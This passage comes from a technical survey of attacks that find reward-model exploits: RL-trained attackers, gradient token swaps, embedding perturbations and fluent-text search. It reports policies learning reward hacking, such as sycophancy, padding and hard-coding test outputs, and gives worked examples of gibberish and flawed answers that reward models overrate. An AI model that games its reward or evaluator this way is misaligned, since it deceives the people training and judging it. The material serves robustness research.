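| Without the threshold | 0% |

The invented example suggests why the last two changes are so harmful. With equal weights, the attacker can get as much reward from very good answers as from exploits. Without the threshold, it can get reward from answers that both models score badly, which never count as successes. Filtering matters less, since nearly three-quarters of the unfiltered answers passed the strict test.

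In the simulation, the second model was trained with the same recipe as the target, on the same data in a different order, but it gave very low scores to the answers that exploited the target. These exploits were therefore errors specific to the target's weights, which another training run did not reproduce. Averaging the two models' scores would have removed the exploit in the table, whose mean score is −0.75.

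The attacks on large public reward models used other existing models as the second scorer. They exposed a different flaw in each target. The Skywork model gave undeserved high scores to responses with repeated prompts, the 70B Nemotron model to long answers containing nonsense, and the 340B Nemotron model to responses with missing punctuation. When Bukharin and colleagues tried the attacks on other targets, they found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models.

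Part of this lack of transfer comes from the method. The 70B model was the second scorer in the attacks on the other two models, so those attackers had learned to write answers that it scores very low. Their failure to exploit it is weak evidence about how much the models' flaws overlap. The attack on the 70B model is more informative because it used an unnamed in-house model as the second scorer, and its exploits did not work on the 340B model either. Exploits found for one reward model therefore can't replace an attack on another.

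### Errors that both reward models share

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss an exploit if all its reward models make the same mistake. The reason is visible if we split each score into the true quality $q$, an error $s$ that both models share, and a separate error for each model:

$$r_1 = q + s + e_1, \qquad r_2 = q + s + e_2$$

The attacker's reward above the threshold is then

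$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + s) + e_1 - \lambda e_2$$

The shared error cancels if $\lambda = 1$, but at $\lambda = 10$ its coefficient is −9, so the attacker loses reward for any answer that both models overrate. For example, a flattering but false answer that scores 1.5 on both models gets a reward of $1.5 - 15 = -13.5$, while an average answer that just clears the threshold gets about zero. Adv-RM therefore steers the search away from flaws that both models share, and a team could attack a reward model that strongly overrates flattery without finding any flattering answers.

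*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about groups of judges in general. Disagreement among judges can reveal errors specific to one judge, but not an error they all share. A shared error shifts the group's average score, so a search against that average can exploit it.

Experiments confirm that such errors exist and that policies learn to exploit them. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), researchers trained policies against individual reward models and against an ensemble, which combined the scores of several reward models. They tracked five kinds of exploit that every member of the ensemble rewarded, and the ensemble prevented none of them. In one, the policy trained against the ensemble doubled the length of its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same problem in grade-school math. A model trained on the combined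 verdicts of several evaluators at first became more accurate. With further training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and it settled into patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators approved.

These shared errors are arguably more important, because averaging several reward models does not remove them. Adv-RM users can miss fewer of them by choosing a second model whose base model and preference data differ from the target's. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that ensembles help most when their members already differ before reward-model training. Even so, reward models trained on similar human preferences can have similar faults.

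### TOMPA and the search outside language

The Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA) needs no second reward model. *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, introduced it as a search over token sequences, most of which mean nothing to a human reader.

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a number in the model's vocabulary. TOMPA places a fixed mapping between the attacker and the reward model, so that the reward model receives different text from what the attacker wrote. The attack has two versions:

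- Identity token mapping keeps the numbers but looks them up in the vocabulary of a different model family. If 500 stands for "dog" in the attacker's vocabulary and for a bracket in the target's, an attacker that writes "dog" delivers a bracket.
- Random permutation shuffles the vocabulary once, before training begins, and keeps the same shuffle throughout.

An attacker that still writes fluent sentences therefore delivers gibberish from the first step, so it doesn't have to unlearn language before exploring other kinds of text. Because the mapping never changes, the attacker can learn which of its own tokens lead to high scores.

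The earlier version of the paper fed the mapped numbers directly into the reward model. In the newest version, the reward model scores the text that the mapping produces. This makes the test more realistic, because ordinary RLHF pipelines pass text from the policy to the reward model, and some token sequences change when converted to text and back.

Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which resembles RLOO but divides by the spread of the rewards in each group:

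$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Consider four responses with scores of −18.5, −18.2, −18.1 and −17.8. All are very low, and they differ by less than a point. Their mean is −18.15 and their standard deviation is 0.25, so their advantages are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation turns small differences among bad scores into a strong training signal, which helps an attacker that starts far from success.

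Zhang and colleagues give the attacker only the scores of its responses, not the reward model's weights or gradients. They took 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sampled eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens for each. The earlier version specifies ten passes over the prompts, for a total of 800,000 scored responses. A team with its own copy of the reward model can easily score that many, but an outsider who pays for each query might not be able to afford it.

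They attacked two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen3-8B. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward model accuracy. The percentages below are the shares of responses that outscored GPT-5's answers.

| | Llama-based target | Qwen-based target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers, mean score | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0% success) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
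| Identity token mapping | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Random permutation | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

The random-token control almost never succeeds. Scrambling fluent text isn't enough either. The untrained attacker's responses, when randomly permuted, averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based target, well below random tokens.

The successful responses to any one prompt have similar scores. Against the Qwen-based model, the lowest of the eight permutation responses averaged 14.04 and the highest 15.49. GPT-5's scores vary much more, and one of its answers reached 18.50. On six of the prompts, all eight permutation responses failed, probably because the attack had found a pattern that scored about 15 and GPT-5's answers to those prompts scored higher.

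The two mappings also led to different exploits of the same model. Against the Llama-based target, identity token mapping produced text fragments in several languages around a reserved control token, repeated many times. Random permutation produced repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat", and scored ten points higher. So a run that succeeds 97.6% of the time can still miss a stronger exploit of the same reward model.

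The identity-mapping responses scored highly only near their full length. Zhang and colleagues cut them at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the pieces. The shortest pieces had negative average scores. Those of 1,792 tokens averaged about +7, still far below GPT-5's score, and the full 2,048 tokens averaged more than +30. Training rewarded the attacker only for finished responses, so it did not directly encourage high scores on shorter pieces. A tester who truncated these responses at 1,500 tokens to save computing would have seen no alarming scores.

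TOMPA shows that a reward model can give extremely high scores to worthless text. It doesn't test how reward models score flattery, padding or confident errors, because its attacker can produce readable sentences only by accident.

### The Hacker in Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues wanted exploits of the kind that ordinary RLHF might discover. Their Hacker starts from the same SFT model as the later RLHF policy, a version of Llama-2-7B, and trains with PPO against a frozen reward model. Its objective has three terms:

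$$J_H = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y)\big] - \beta_H\, D_{\text{KL}}(H\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})$$

The first term is the proxy reward. In the second, a detector called the Auditor estimates the probability $A(x,y)$ that a high-scoring response is genuinely good. The logarithm of this probability is close to zero if the response passes as genuine and strongly negative if the Auditor flags it. The KL term keeps the Hacker's language close to the SFT model's. The weights are $\lambda_A = 0.5$ and $\beta_H = 0.1$.

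A crude exploit might have a proxy score of 2.0 and an Auditor probability of 0.05. The detection term adds $0.5 \times \log 0.05 \approx -1.5$, for a total of about 0.5. A subtler exploit with a proxy score of 1.2 and an Auditor probability of 0.8 totals about 1.1. If the two are equally likely under the SFT model, training favors the subtler one.

The Auditor is a small neural network that reads the activations in the reward model's last layer before the score. It trains alongside the Hacker. Its examples of genuine responses are the preferred answers in the human preference data, and its examples of exploits are the current Hacker's responses and up to 1,000 stored earlier responses that scored well and escaped detection.

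These labels are approximate. At the start the Hacker is identical to the SFT model, so the Auditor learns to treat ordinary SFT answers as exploits. It may partly learn to tell the Hacker's writing from the dataset's rather than bad answers from good ones. Beigi and colleagues expect the signal to improve as the Hacker starts producing real exploits.

Training two opposed networks is unstable. If the Auditor becomes too good too soon, it flags everything, and the Hacker gets no signal about which changes would help. If the Auditor is too weak, the Hacker has no pressure to make its exploits harder to detect. ARA updates the Auditor once for every five Hacker updates during the first 200 steps. After that, it updates the Auditor only while the Hacker is succeeding, defined as the Auditor's average probability for recent Hacker responses being above a set level. The Hacker also trains against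 a slowly changing average of past Auditors, so that it doesn't adapt to every fluctuation.

A good answer can also satisfy this objective, since it earns a high proxy score and a high Auditor probability. The objective therefore doesn't guarantee exploits, whereas Adv-RM tries to do so by penalizing the second score. Beigi and colleagues compared three ways of combining the proxy score with the Auditor's estimate. The logarithmic version gave a "verified exploit yield" of 0.71, subtracting a penalty in proportion to the Auditor's suspicion gave 0.63, and multiplying the score by the Auditor's estimate gave 0.44. They attribute the low figure to multiplication drawing the Hacker towards ordinary good answers. The logarithmic version can also do this, though evidently to a lesser degree.

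A Hacker was trained in one of three domains, and its behavior was then measured in all three. Sycophancy is measured as the rate at which a model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length bias is padding in summaries. Code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Behavior measured | SFT model | Trained on sycophancy | Trained on length bias | Trained on code gaming | Trained on all three |
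|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 41.8% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| Length bias | 8.1% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 31.4% | 78.1% |
| Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% | 22.6% | 61.3% | 59.7% |

Training on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the Hacker never received a reward for agreeing with anyone. Training on sycophancy also raised code gaming, from 4.2% to 28.3%. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the Hacker acquires a general habit of seeking reward.

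The numbers don't support all of their claims about the pattern. They describe code gaming as the domain that spread most strongly to the others, but training on sycophancy raised the other two rates by 27 and 24 points, compared with 23 and 23 for code gaming. They also state that training on all three domains produced higher rates than training on any single domain, but this is true only for length bias. The combined Hacker was slightly less sycophantic than the one trained on sycophancy alone and gamed slightly fewer tests than the one trained on code gaming alone.

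The spread could also have occurred because long training on a narrow task can weaken a model's other abilities, and a weakened model may abandon correct answers more easily. Training another copy for equally long on coding tasks that it could not game would help to distinguish a habit of exploitation from a general loss of ability.

Figures from outside the training domain describe behavior that no reward model selected, so they don't show that a reward model can be exploited. If a Hacker trained on code also flatters users, its flattering answers count as exploits of the chat reward model only if that model gives them high scores.

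### Comparing the three attackers

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) studies process reward models, which score the steps of a solution and not only the final answer. It classifies attacks by the access they require. Training a policy with reinforcement learning requires only reward scores, while a gradient-based search for adversarial tokens requires the reward model's weights. Adv-RM and TOMPA need only scores. The Hacker is a partial exception because its Auditor reads the reward model's activations, which are unavailable through a service that returns only scores.

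| | Adv-RM | TOMPA | ARA's Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Scores from the target and a second reward model | Scores from the target | Scores and internal activations of the target |
| Text found | Mostly natural language with gross flaws | Meaningless repeated fragments | Fluent flattery, padding and code that games tests |
| What it misses | Errors that both reward models share | Flaws in readable text | Crude exploits that the Auditor flags, and faults in the preference data |

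The Hacker has difficulty with faults in the preference data because the Auditor treats the preferred answers as genuine. If labelers consistently chose confident answers over correct ones, the Auditor would classify confident errors as genuine. Beigi and colleagues concede that ARA may not handle failures that originate in the data. Adv-RM has a similar weakness when both of its reward models learned from the same labels.

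A low exploit rate may mean that the reward model is robust or that the attacker's training failed. The training curves help distinguish these cases. In a working Adv-RM run, the target's score rises while the second model's score falls. If both rise, the attacker is probably writing good answers, and $\lambda$ may be too small. If both fall, the threshold is not working, and the sign of $C$ is the first thing to check.

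A TOMPA run has failed if the scores stay near those of random tokens. One possible cause is that the eight responses to each prompt have become identical, which leaves GRPO no differences to learn from. With the Hacker, a failed run may show Auditor probabilities stuck near zero for every response. If both the probabilities and the proxy scores are high, the Hacker may have found well-hidden exploits or learned to write good answers, and only a reference judgment can distinguish the two. A run can also be too short to find exploits. In all three of ARA's domains, the exploit rates stayed near their starting level for the first 1,500 steps.

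A failed attack can make an exploitable reward model look robust. Without its threshold, Adv-RM had a measured success rate of zero against the same reward model that the complete method had exploited 92.9% of the time. As a positive control, a tester can train a copy of the reward model on preference pairs in which answers containing some odd phrase always win, then run the attacker on that copy. If the attacker doesn't find the phrase or some other exploit, its failure on the real reward model is not evidence of robustness.

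## Attacks that edit a response token by token

Training an attacker takes hours of reinforcement learning. A simpler approach is to edit one finished response a little at a time, keeping the changes that raise the score. A tester who has the reward model's weights can use the gradient to guide these edits, since it gives the direction of change in the input that raises the score fastest. This works directly for images, where an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't make a similarly small change from "perhaps" towards "clearly".

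### Estimating the effect of a swap

A reward model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector that usually has thousands of dimensions. The score is a smooth function of these vectors, so it has a gradient with respect to each of them, even though only certain vectors correspond to tokens. HotFlip, a method from 2018 for changing the labels that text classifiers assign, uses this gradient to estimate the effect of each possible swap. If $z_i$ is the token at position $i$, $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $i$, then the estimated change from replacing $z_i$ with $v$ is

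$$\hat\Delta_i(v) = (E_v - E_{z_i})\cdot g_i$$

This first-order estimate treats the score as linear around the current embedding. One backward pass through the reward model gives $g_i$ for every position, and the estimates for the whole vocabulary then need only multiplication.

In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, the response is "Sydney is perhaps the capital of Australia", which is false, and the attacker may replace "perhaps". Suppose the score depends on the embedding $(a,b)$ of the word in that position as $r = 4a - a^2 + b$. "Perhaps" is at $(1,0)$, so the score is 3 and the gradient $(4-2a,\,1)$ is $(2,1)$.

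| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Exact new score | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| definitely | (4, 1) | 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 | 1 | −2 |
| clearly | (2, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 | 5 | +2 |
| hardly | (0, 1) | 2×(−1) + 1×1 = −1 | 1 | −2 |

The estimate ranks "definitely" first, but that swap lowers the score. The estimate is wrong because the embedding of "definitely" is far from that of "perhaps", and the slope changes between them. An attacker who keeps the two words with the best estimates and scores both exactly will choose "clearly", which makes the false claim more confident and raises its score from 3 to 5.

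Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding strings that jailbreak chat models, combines the estimate with an exact check. According to *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), each iteration uses the gradient to pick the $k$ most promising tokens for each position, computes the true objective for candidates that each swap one token, and keeps the best candidate. GCG takes the gradient with respect to a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the current token and 0 for all others. This gives $E_v\cdot g_i$, which ranks the tokens at a position in the same order as HotFlip's formula, because the term HotFlip subtracts is the same for all of them.

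The gradient saves a lot of computation. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used GCG to make judge models answer "yes" by adding three tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there would be 300,000 possible single swaps. The gradient reduced these to 256 per position, or 768 in all, and each iteration evaluated 128 candidates exactly. The estimate can be quite rough because the true loss still decides the final swap, so *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) can replace the gradient with a learned prediction of it. A bad estimate wastes evaluations on poor candidates, but the exact check keeps the attacker from mistaking a harmful swap for a useful one.

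*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) applied GCG to a reward model to search for responses with the highest or lowest possible scores, using the squared distance from a target score as the loss. If the target is above every score the search reaches, minimizing this loss selects the same token swaps as maximizing the score. Many of the highest-scoring responses were ungrammatical.

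### Attacks on the embeddings

Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids discrete tokens altogether by changing the embeddings themselves. It adds a small vector $\delta$ to them, moves $\delta$ in the direction that raises the score, and pulls it back if it has grown longer than a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta + \eta\, g/\lVert g\rVert\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ shortens any vector longer than $\epsilon$ to length $\epsilon$. When the attack maximizes a loss instead of the score, $g$ is the gradient of the loss.

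In the Sydney example with $\epsilon = 0.5$, one full step moves the embedding of "perhaps" from $(1,0)$ to about $(1.45,\,0.22)$ and raises the score from 3 to 3.9. No word has that embedding, and the nearest word is still "perhaps", so rounding to the nearest word undoes the attack. Real embeddings have the same problem because even 100,000 tokens are spread very thinly across a space with thousands of dimensions.

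A successful PGD attack may therefore not correspond to any text a policy could write. A failed attack isn't reassuring either, because the nearest other words in the example are 1.4 away, so a search within 0.5 never tests replacing one word with another. Tamber and colleagues train their models with PGD, taking a single step on the embeddings of the prompt and the response, and test them with attacks that produce actual text.

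### Adding tokens to flawed solutions

*Reward Under Attack* targets process reward models for mathematics, starting with continuous vectors and gradually forcing them to become real tokens. The Skywork models estimate the probability that a solution will succeed, so the paper uses their score for the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so the paper uses its lowest step score.

The attack looks for one sequence of $k$ tokens that raises the scores of eight flawed solutions at once. The solutions are to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. At first, each added token is a mixture of the whole vocabulary, with probability $p_{i,v}$ for token $v$ at position $i$, and the reward model receives a blend of embeddings. The optimizer maximizes the average reward $R$ minus a penalty for undecided mixtures:

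$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{(q,\tau)} R(q,\tau\oplus e) \;-\; \lambda\,\Omega, \qquad \Omega = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_v p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v}$$

In this formula, $q$ is the question, $\tau$ is the flawed solution, and $\tau\oplus e$ is the solution with the sequence added. The penalty $\Omega$ is the entropy of the mixtures. An even mixture of two tokens adds 0.69 to it, and a single token adds nothing. $\lambda$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations, so the optimizer can explore mixtures freely at first but has to settle on real tokens by the end.

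The researchers put the sequence after the solution for the Skywork models but before it for the Qwen model, because text after the first wrong step could not affect Qwen's score for that step. They then tried the same sequences on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 examination.

| Process reward model | 2024 solutions, no added tokens | 2024, 100 tokens | 2025 solutions, no added tokens | 2025, 100 tokens |
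|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The rise from 0.237 to 0.954 occurred only with the smallest model, but the paper's introduction claims more generally that 100-token sequences push rewards above 0.9 on flawed reasoning. The larger Skywork model reached at most 0.352, with 50 tokens, and the Qwen model's score fell.

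The evidence of a serious fault in the smallest model is strong despite the small sample. The sequence worked almost as well on the 2025 problems, which the optimizer never saw. The optimized tokens were mostly formatting and connectors such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which can't repair a wrong solution, so no judge is needed to confirm that the higher score is undeserved. Shorter sequences worked much less well. Fifty tokens raised the score on the 2024 solutions only to 0.576, and a single token raised it only to 0.289. However, a single continuous vector, which can take values that no token has, raised the reward substantially.

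The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. Adding one token lowered the larger Skywork model's score from 0.287 to 0.222 and the Qwen model's from 0.658 to 0.355. Every token may lower the score, or the optimizer may have failed to find one that raises it. A tester could find out which is true for one added token by trying the entire vocabulary. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* describes this kind of exhaustive search as possible for single-token responses.

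The gradient attack on the Qwen model in *Reward Under Attack* failed, but this was not evidence of robustness, because ordinary reinforcement learning in the same paper raised the model's reward to 1.0 with an empty opening phrase. The paper suggests that taking the lowest step score protects the model against this attack, because a change that raises one step's score lowers another's.

The researchers also measured how the reward changed when they perturbed the added tokens, plotted it as a surface, and computed the volume underneath. For the 1.5B model with 100 tokens, the volume was 1.50 around the optimized sequence and 0.69 around random tokens. They conclude that the attack found a wide peak, where nearby variants also score highly, which would make the exploit easier to find. But volume depends on both height and width, so a tall, narrow peak can have the same volume as a low, broad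 one. Volume is also a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded, because the largest volume with 100 tokens, 1.57, was for the Qwen model, whose score the attack had lowered.

### Typos, token swaps and word swaps

Tamber and colleagues attacked reward models for general chat by editing rejected answers until they outscored the chosen one. They took three rejected answers to each of 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 and compared three kinds of edit:

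- Rudimentary edits insert, delete or swap characters, and duplicate, delete or swap words.
- HotFlip edits replace tokens according to the gradient estimate. Only these require the reward model's weights.
- Masked-language-model edits hide a word and let ModernBERT-large, a model trained to fill gaps in text, propose a replacement that fits the context.

All three used beam search, which follows several versions of the text at once so that one unlucky edit doesn't end the attack. At each step, the search makes 16 variants of each of 16 texts, scores all 256, and keeps the best 16. Up to eight of the 16 may come from the previous step. The search stops at the first success or after 512 steps, so it can score up to about 131,000 variants of one answer. The HotFlip test of a 3-billion-parameter reward model took roughly 24 hours on one H100 GPU.

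None of the models below had known adversarial training. The first is the researchers' own, and the others are public Skywork-Reward-V2 models. The average number of steps is in parentheses, with each failure counted as 512 steps.

| Reward model | Rudimentary | HotFlip | Masked language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues' 3B | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Skywork-V2 1B | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
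| Skywork-V2 3B | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| Skywork-V2 8B | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

Access to the weights helped surprisingly little. On the first model, the gradient-guided attack needed almost as many steps as random typos, and on the 1B Skywork model it needed more. Masked-language-model edits, which use only the reward model's scores, succeeded most often on all four models, so keeping a reward model's weights secret would not protect it from this kind of attack.

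Size didn't determine robustness either. The 3B Skywork model was harder to attack than both the 1B and 8B versions. It was also much harder to attack than the researchers' own model, which was trained from the same base model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but on far less data than Skywork's 26 million preference pairs. The amount and quality of the data probably matter, although the comparison doesn't isolate their effects.

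Because failures count as 512 steps, the averages combine how often an attack fails with how long it takes to succeed. For rudimentary edits, the figures imply that successful attacks took about 68 steps on the first model and about 224 on the 3B Skywork model. The number of steps also depends on the chosen answer's initial lead over the rejected one. If each edit gains 0.05 points, an attack needs 60 steps to close a 3-point gap and 120 to close a 6-point gap, even though the reward model is equally sensitive to each edit. Reporting the initial gap and the average gain per edit would separate the effect of the gap from that of the model's sensitivity.

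Some masked-language-model edits may succeed because they improve the answer, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that many single swaps may be valid in context. In one of their examples, the rejected answer is a guide to building a generator of racial slurs and the chosen answer is a refusal. After 195 word swaps in the later steps, the guide outscored the refusal. The edited steps include a garbled warning that generating racist content is illegal, which may explain some of the gain. But the earlier instructions remained, so the answer was still bad and the reward model was wrong to score it higher.

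The same researchers also inserted unrelated sentences into chosen answers and counted a success if the score rose at all. This happened in 2.3% of trials on their own model and in 0.5% to 2.0% on the Skywork models. The reward models seem far more robust here than in the other tests, but each trial used a randomly drawn sentence instead of searching for one that worked. If trials on the same answer were independent, an attacker who tried 100 sentences at a rate of 2.3% would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The real figure is probably lower because some answers don't score higher with any inserted sentence. The successes range from trivial increases to clear faults, such as a refusal that scored higher after the researchers added an opening statement that the model was ignoring its instructions.

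### Why synonym and style attacks found little

These success rates seem to contradict Bukharin and colleagues, who found that the synonym attack TextFooler and the style attack StyleAdv never passed the strict test in simulation. They explain that both methods were designed to attack older and weaker models such as BERT, not reward models, which learn from pairs of answers. They add that small changes in meaning rarely make the reward model and the gold model disagree.

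The starting answer probably matters as much as the attack. Both methods began with an answer from the SFT model, usually one of ordinary quality. Swapping in a few synonyms keeps the answer's meaning roughly intact, so it is unlikely to lower the gold score below the strict test's cutoff of −1.96.

In a hypothetical example, a set of synonym swaps raises the proxy score by 0.6 standard deviations and lowers the gold score by 0.2. If the original answer is average on both, the edited answer has a proxy score of 0.6 and a gold score of −0.2, so it passes the standard test against the original but fails the strict one. If the original is a bad answer with a proxy score of −0.5 and a gold score of −2.2, the same swaps give 0.1 and −2.4, and the edited answer passes both tests. The reward model is equally sensitive to the swaps in both cases, but only an attack that starts from a bad answer can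 use them to produce a clear exploit.

TextFooler also had a much smaller search budget, with at most 100 variants per answer, while the beam search could score more than a thousand times as many. A small search can badly understate the success rate, as it did in the retriever experiment. Running TextFooler from rejected answers with the larger budget would help separate the effects of the starting answer, the budget and the type of edit, but no one has done this.

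TextFooler's successes under the standard test are also weak evidence of exploits. Human annotators found that it succeeded against the three public reward models in 13% to 20% of cases. But the attack always submitted the variant with the largest gain in proxy score, and picking answers by score can produce rates this high by chance.

### Whether a language model would write the text

Editing attacks measure how sensitive the score is to changes around a particular response. They don't measure how likely a policy is to write the result. *AdvJudge-Zero* gives an idea of how unlikely it can be. The strings that GCG found had perplexities of $10^6$ to $10^8$, compared with $10^0$ to $10^2$ for strings that the paper's own method sampled from a language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so a string of $n$ tokens has probability

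$$P(\text{string}) = \text{perplexity}^{-n}$$

A three-token string with a perplexity of $10^6$ has a probability of $10^{-18}$, compared with $10^{-6}$ at a perplexity of 100. Guessing uniformly from 100,000 tokens gives a perplexity of $10^5$, so the GCG strings were less likely than they would be under random guessing. An ordinary training run would almost certainly never sample one, unless more likely strings also earned some reward and led the policy towards it.

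HotFlip and rudimentary edits both tend to turn the text into nonsense. Masked-language-model edits keep it much more readable, but they may still produce sentences that the policy would hardly ever write after a given prompt. Hundreds of edits can also change the text so much that the attack no longer tests sensitivity to small changes.

A tester can undo the edits one at a time to see which ones the high score depends on. If the score stays high with only a few readable words changed, the exploit is much closer to something a policy might produce. If the score depends on a broken character or a rare token, a filter for malformed text may be enough to stop the exploit.

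## Finding failures in fluent text

A fluent exploit is more likely to come up in ordinary training than one made of rare tokens and broken characters, because each of its words has a reasonable probability given the words before it. Fluency alone doesn't make an exploit likely, since a well-written paragraph about tax law is still a very unlikely answer to a question about boiling eggs. But a tester who wants to know which exploits might come up in training should start with text that a language model could plausibly write.

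### Choosing among likely tokens

Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, builds an answer one token at a time. At each step, REFORM takes the $k$ most probable next tokens from a language model. It uses the reward model to score the unfinished answer with each of these tokens added, and favors the token that moves the score in the wrong direction. This is a form of controlled decoding, which other researchers use to steer a frozen model towards better answers.

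The choice of language model determines whether the answer is good or bad. To find good answers that score too low, Pathmanathan and Huang use a policy $\pi_D$ trained on human preferences. To find bad answers that score too high, which are exploits, they flip the labels in the preference data and train a policy $\pi_{D^-}$ to write what people rejected. If $V_k$ is the set of proposed tokens and $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far, the rules for the next token are

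$$\text{falsely high:}\quad \arg\max_{v\in V_k}\big[r_\theta(x,[y_{<i},v]) + \alpha\log\pi_{D^-}(v\mid x,y_{<i})\big]$$

$$\text{falsely low:}\quad \arg\min_{v\in V_k}\big[r_\theta(x,[y_{<i},v]) - \alpha\log\pi_{D}(v\mid x,y_{<i})\big]$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight fluency gets. The paper prints a plus sign in the rule for falsely low scores, which must be a mistake. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so minimizing the printed sum favors the least likely tokens, although the term is meant to keep the text coherent.

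In an invented example, a user asks how to break into a neighbor's house, and the answer so far is "I can't help you with". The policy proposes three words, and $\alpha = 1$.

| Next word | Probability | Reward | Printed rule | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 1.51 |
| breaking | 0.30 | 0.2 | −1.00 | 1.40 |
| burgling | 0.02 | −0.1 | −4.01 | 3.81 |

Each rule picks the word with the lowest value. The printed rule picks "burgling", while the corrected rule picks "breaking", which lowers the reward almost as much and is fifteen times as likely. The answer is still a refusal, so a low reward would be an error.

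The code in the paper's appendix has the right sign. It turns the negated rewards into probabilities, adds the policy's token probabilities, and samples from a softmax of the sums. Each sum lies between 0 and 2, so at the code's temperature of 0.6 the best of five tokens is chosen at most about 88% of the time, and two runs on the same prompt will usually produce different answers. The rule for falsely high scores is correct as printed, so the misprint doesn't affect a search for exploits.

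A more serious limitation is that the reward model has to score unfinished answers, although it was trained on finished ones. Ideally, the search would average the final score over all the ways the answer might continue, but this would take far too much computation. Pathmanathan and Huang use the score of the unfinished answer instead, relying on earlier experiments in which it was a workable substitute. The search can still miss an exploit whose opening words score badly.

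### What REFORM found

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the search on 512 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless and PKU BeaverTails, using Mistral 7B as the base model. They compared it with two baselines that don't search against the reward model. The first prompts a language model to perturb an answer at random. The second, attribute-based prompting, gives a language model both answers, their scores and an attribute that might explain the difference, then has it rewrite one answer to change that attribute.

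REFORM found failures more often than either baseline among preferred answers, but had no clear advantage among non-preferred answers. The paper gives these rates only as bar charts, based on one attempt per example. Pathmanathan and Huang set $k$ to 5. With $k$ at 10 or more, the search found more failures among non-preferred answers, but the text became less readable.

Only the result for non-preferred answers is relevant to an exploit rate. Based on this evidence, REFORM may find exploits no more often than simple prompts to a language model do.

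The attribute-based baseline may look better than it is. Its prompt asks for a rewrite that makes the non-preferred answer better than the preferred one. If the language model succeeds, the reward model should score the new answer higher, so the reversal is not a failure. REFORM avoids this problem by using a policy that learned to write bad answers.

In one of REFORM's exploits, a user asks how to steal and share someone's personal data. The chosen answer scored 3.4 and the rejected one 2.8. REFORM's answer was easy to follow and scored 6.0, although it contained misspellings such as "illeagly" and listed Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange, as a security product.

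The paper's readability measure penalizes such flaws only lightly. It is $(400 - \text{perplexity})/400$, where perplexity is calculated with GPT-2, an older language model, so a text with a perplexity of 200 still gets 0.5. The calculation also includes the prompt, so a long, well-written prompt can hide a garbled answer.

REFORM's exploits also consist of tokens that are likely only under the policy trained on flipped preferences. The SFT model may give these tokens much lower probabilities, so a tester should calculate those probabilities before assuming that training is likely to produce the exploits.

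### Changing the instructions and leaving the answer alone

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) kept answers fluent by training a language model to write preambles instead of editing the answers. A preamble is a set of instructions that a chat model receives before the user's question. A frozen chat model answers the question with the preamble, and a frozen judge model scores the answer from 1 to 10 without seeing the preamble. The judge is Command R+, a general language model, but the method needs only scores, so a reward model could replace it.

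For each training question, the generator $\pi$ writes two preambles, $p$ and $p'$, which lead to answers with scores $R$ and $R'$. Training minimizes

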